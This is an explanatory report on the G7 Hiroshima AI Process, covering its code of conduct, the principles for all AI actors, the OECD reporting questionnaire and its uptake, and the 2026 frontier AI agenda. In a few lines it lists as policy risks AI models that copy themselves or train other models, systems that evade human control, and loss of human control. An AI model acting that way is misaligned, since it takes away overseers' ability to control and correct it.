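The G7 leaders called on organizations developing advanced AI systems to commit to the code of conduct, which has the same eleven headings as the developer principles. Most of them follow the ministers' September outline. In their final order, they ask developers to:

1. assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life;
2. deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
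3. publish capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses;
4. work towards sharing information and reporting incidents;
5. adopt and disclose governance and risk policies;
6. invest in security;
7. mark AI-generated content where technically feasible;
8. prioritise research and investment that reduce risks;
9. prioritise systems that help with global problems;
10. support technical standards;
11. control input data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

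A June 2026 guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that the principles set the direction and the code gives the concrete actions. Under the code's first heading, for instance, the G7 listed dangers for developers to examine, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

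Some of the points are much easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published an account of its model's limitations. But a company could spend very little on safety research and still say it "prioritises" that research, because the G7 set no amount.

The leaders had promised to update the code as necessary, but the ministry's guide still listed the same eleven actions in June 2026. The G7 has put most of its later effort into getting companies to report on the code, and much less into rewriting it.

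### Extending the principles to everyone

On 1 December 2023 the G7 digital ministers endorsed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It combined the OECD's stocktaking report, the principles, the code and a set of joint projects, such as an international competition to find ways to counter disinformation. The principles for all AI actors were the only new set of rules.

The ministers said that all AI actors should apply the eleven developer principles "when and as relevant and appropriate, in appropriate forms". They didn't write separate duties for companies that deploy AI or for people who use it. They accepted that only developers could carry out some parts, but they did not exempt users of open-source models. They wanted each actor's effort to match its role and the risk of the system.

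The ministers also added a twelfth principle, on trustworthy and responsible use. Under it, AI actors should look for ways to improve their own understanding of AI and, where appropriate, other people's, including of how AI can worsen disinformation. The ministers also encouraged AI actors to share information about new risks and vulnerabilities.

Take a newspaper that illustrates articles with an image generator made by another company. It did not train the model and can't secure the weights, so the principles on those matters mostly fall away. It probably has no AI research budget either. Several of the others still apply in a smaller form:

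- Before adopting the tool, the editors should consider what could go wrong, such as readers taking a synthetic picture of a politician for a photograph (principle 1).
- After publication, they should correct mistakes and tell the developer about serious failures (2 and 4).
- They should have a policy on AI images and let readers see it (5).
- They should label the pictures and leave any watermark in place (7).
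- They should not upload a source's private photographs or another agency's copyrighted ones (11).
- They should train their staff to use the generator and recognise its faults (12).

This is one reasonable reading, and the editors could choose a narrower one. The ministers let each actor decide what is relevant. They "called on" developers to commit to the code, but "encouraged" actors in general to follow the principles. The G7 would not penalize a newspaper that only added a caption.

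The Canadian government later tried to make the texts more usable for small firms that buy AI. Its toolkit, which the Japanese ministry's guide summarises, lists principles 1, 2 and 10 as especially hard for these firms. The toolkit sensibly advises them to choose suppliers whose products already meet technical standards.

### Beyond the G7

In Kyoto, Kishida had promised wider consultation, but his main step towards it came after the G7 had finished writing the principles and code. On 2 May 2024, at an OECD event in Paris, he announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support "the spirit" of the process. It started with 49 countries and regions, many of them OECD members, and their task was to help put the principles and code into practice. At the event he also promised Japanese support for technology that verifies who published a piece of content,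 which he had favoured in Kyoto.

The Friends Group had 57 countries and one region in October 2025, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and had grown to 66 members by March 2026. By August 2026 the ministry listed 70 members, made up of 69 countries and the European Union, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. A parallel Partners' Community for companies, international bodies and civil-society groups had 52 members by October 2025.

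Membership requires little of a government, so attendance better shows how many members are active. Thirty-four of the 66 members took part in the group's second in-person meeting, in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Nine sent ministers, including Cambodia, Laos, Indonesia and Peru. Ema Arisa and Singapore's Denise Wong, who had both been on the Kyoto panel, moderated discussions. Brazil, whose diplomat had asked in Kyoto for the work to move to multilateral bodies, attended only as an observer.

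At the end of the meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced its Action Plan 2026, a list of activities that governments, companies and other organisations had volunteered to lead. Some of the activities are specific. Singapore and Japan planned to compare the code with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' AI guide, Thailand planned a workshop with the OECD, and the World Bank and Japan offered an AI academy covering skills, infrastructure and systems for local languages. SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned a workshop on modelling the large-scale risks of the most capable systems.

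Other entries describe what companies were already doing. Google's covers documentation for its models and its work on social problems, and Salesforce's mentions a free training site with more than six million users. No government promised in the plan to pass a law or change its regulation.

Kishida widened support for the process and gave poorer countries some access to training. He did much less to share control over the rules. Countries that joined in 2024 or later endorsed texts that the G7 had already agreed.

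### From a code to a questionnaire

In December 2023 the ministers repeated the G7's promise to develop proposals for monitoring tools. After the earlier disagreement about naming companies that failed to comply, the G7 settled on a questionnaire in which companies describe themselves.

Italy took this up during its 2024 presidency. Twenty organisations in ten countries tried out a draft that summer, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. The first version had 39 items under seven themes, which the Japanese ministry's guide matches to the points of the code:

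| Theme | What organisations describe | Points of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | Risk assessments, testing | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| Managing risks and information security | Data quality, privacy, cybersecurity, handling of vulnerabilities | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| Transparency about advanced AI systems | Published capabilities and limitations, data sources | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Governance and incident management | Policies, incident records, staff training | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
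| Content authentication and provenance | Labels, watermarks | 7, 10 |
| Research and investment | AI safety projects, work on social risks | 1, 8 |
| Human and global interests | Digital literacy, projects on global problems | 9 |

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. Its *A milestone in international AI transparency* names organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, seven Japanese companies and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The scheme focused on developers of the most advanced systems, but any organisation could take part.

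In September 2025 the OECD paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito) analysed the 20 reports available by then. The OECD (2025) said in announcing the results that many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. These included adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and the use of AI tools to study how models behave. Participants also told the OECD that the exercise had helped them coordinate internally, according to *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

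The analysis can't establish how common these practices are among AI developers, because it relied on 20 self-descriptions from organisations that had chosen to write one. A company with little to show had good reason not to take part. The answers were also hard to compare. Hersey (2025) reported in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that they varied widely, partly because the questionnaire was so unstructured.

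The OECD tried to fix this in version 2.0, launched in Paris on 28 May 2026. Organisations now choose many of their answers from set options and add written explanations. There are separate questions for companies that develop models, companies that build applications on them and companies that only deploy AI (OECD, 2026). Version 2.0 also covers agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

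Version 2.0 therefore extended reporting beyond developers, much as the all-actor principles had extended the rules. The newspaper with the image generator could now file a report by answering the questions for deployers.

According to the Japanese ministry's guide, 57 organisations had said by the launch that they would use version 2.0. The OECD's public list shows 31 reports dated 2 October 2026 and four more from November. The first version received 25 reports in total.

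Much of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026. None of the first 25 reports was French, but nine of October's 31 were, including one from RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Seven Japanese companies reported, the same number as in the first batch in April 2025. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed again. SoftBank and Preferred Networks, which had reported in 2025 and pledged to use the new version, were not on the list by late November. Neither was France's Mistral AI, which had made the same pledge.

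### The argument over voluntary rules

The main criticism is that companies decide whether to take part, write their own reports and face no inspection. The OECD acknowledges next to its list that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them. Organisations that take part can receive recognition under the scheme's brand, but this doesn't certify that they comply with the code.

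The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group that has since joined the Partners' Community, argued for laws on AI in a statement to the G7 in June 2025. It welcomed the company reports as a step towards accountability, but said voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It wanted the G7 to ban AI that violates human rights and to require the termination of systems that evade human control.

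A company can also avoid scrutiny by not reporting. In Kyoto, Meta's Nick Clegg named transparency as the most important goal, yet Meta was not among the 25 organisations that reported under the first version.

Supporters of the framework answer that common disclosure is useful even without enforcement. Organisations that answer the same questions give what the OECD calls "comparable information on their AI practices". Customers and regulators can then see what each organisation does, and companies can copy good methods. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) also gives comparability as an aim.

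The other part of the defence is that the framework works across legal systems. A French company under the EU's AI Act and a Japanese company following government guidelines can both fill in the same form. Hersey found that the companies' reports emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI, so outsiders can also use the reports to see how binding law in one place affects companies elsewhere.

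The legal argument is stronger than the claim about comparison. That claim was weak for the free-text version, and set answers should improve it, but readers can still compare only what companies say about themselves. The G7 has built the self-assessment that Murai Jun asked for on the Kyoto panel but left out the independent check.

Some companies have since promised more elsewhere. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine countries, including Japan, and the heads of nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris that credited the Hiroshima process with helping to lay the groundwork. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Dutch government, commits them to comply strictly with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. This is much closer to what critics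 of the framework want, although the declaration is also a political promise. The United States, Germany and Italy did not sign.

### Frontier AI on the G7's agenda in 2026

The G7 has kept using the process while turning to dangers that its ministers barely discussed in 2023. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers (G7, 2026) praised the revised reporting framework and the Friends Group's plan. They also planned talks on making AI risk assessment methods easier to compare. In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

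The ministers met again online on 20 October 2026, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. 春夏冬 reports that the statement covers misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological or radiological weapons, as well as unintended model behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control.

The ministers discussed what companies could do about these risks at every stage of development, including before release. They also saw a need for G7 members to coordinate how they identify and share information about risks and incidents. France described the Hiroshima AI Process as part of the basis for this work and listed the reporting framework among the existing tools governments could use. Japan's minister, Fujii Hisayuki, said the process had to respond quickly to new risks.

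One option was a dedicated high-level group to coordinate four existing G7 groups that deal with parts of the problem, in the digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign-policy tracks. It would step in if a serious development in frontier AI cut across their work. The ministers did not decide whether to create the group.
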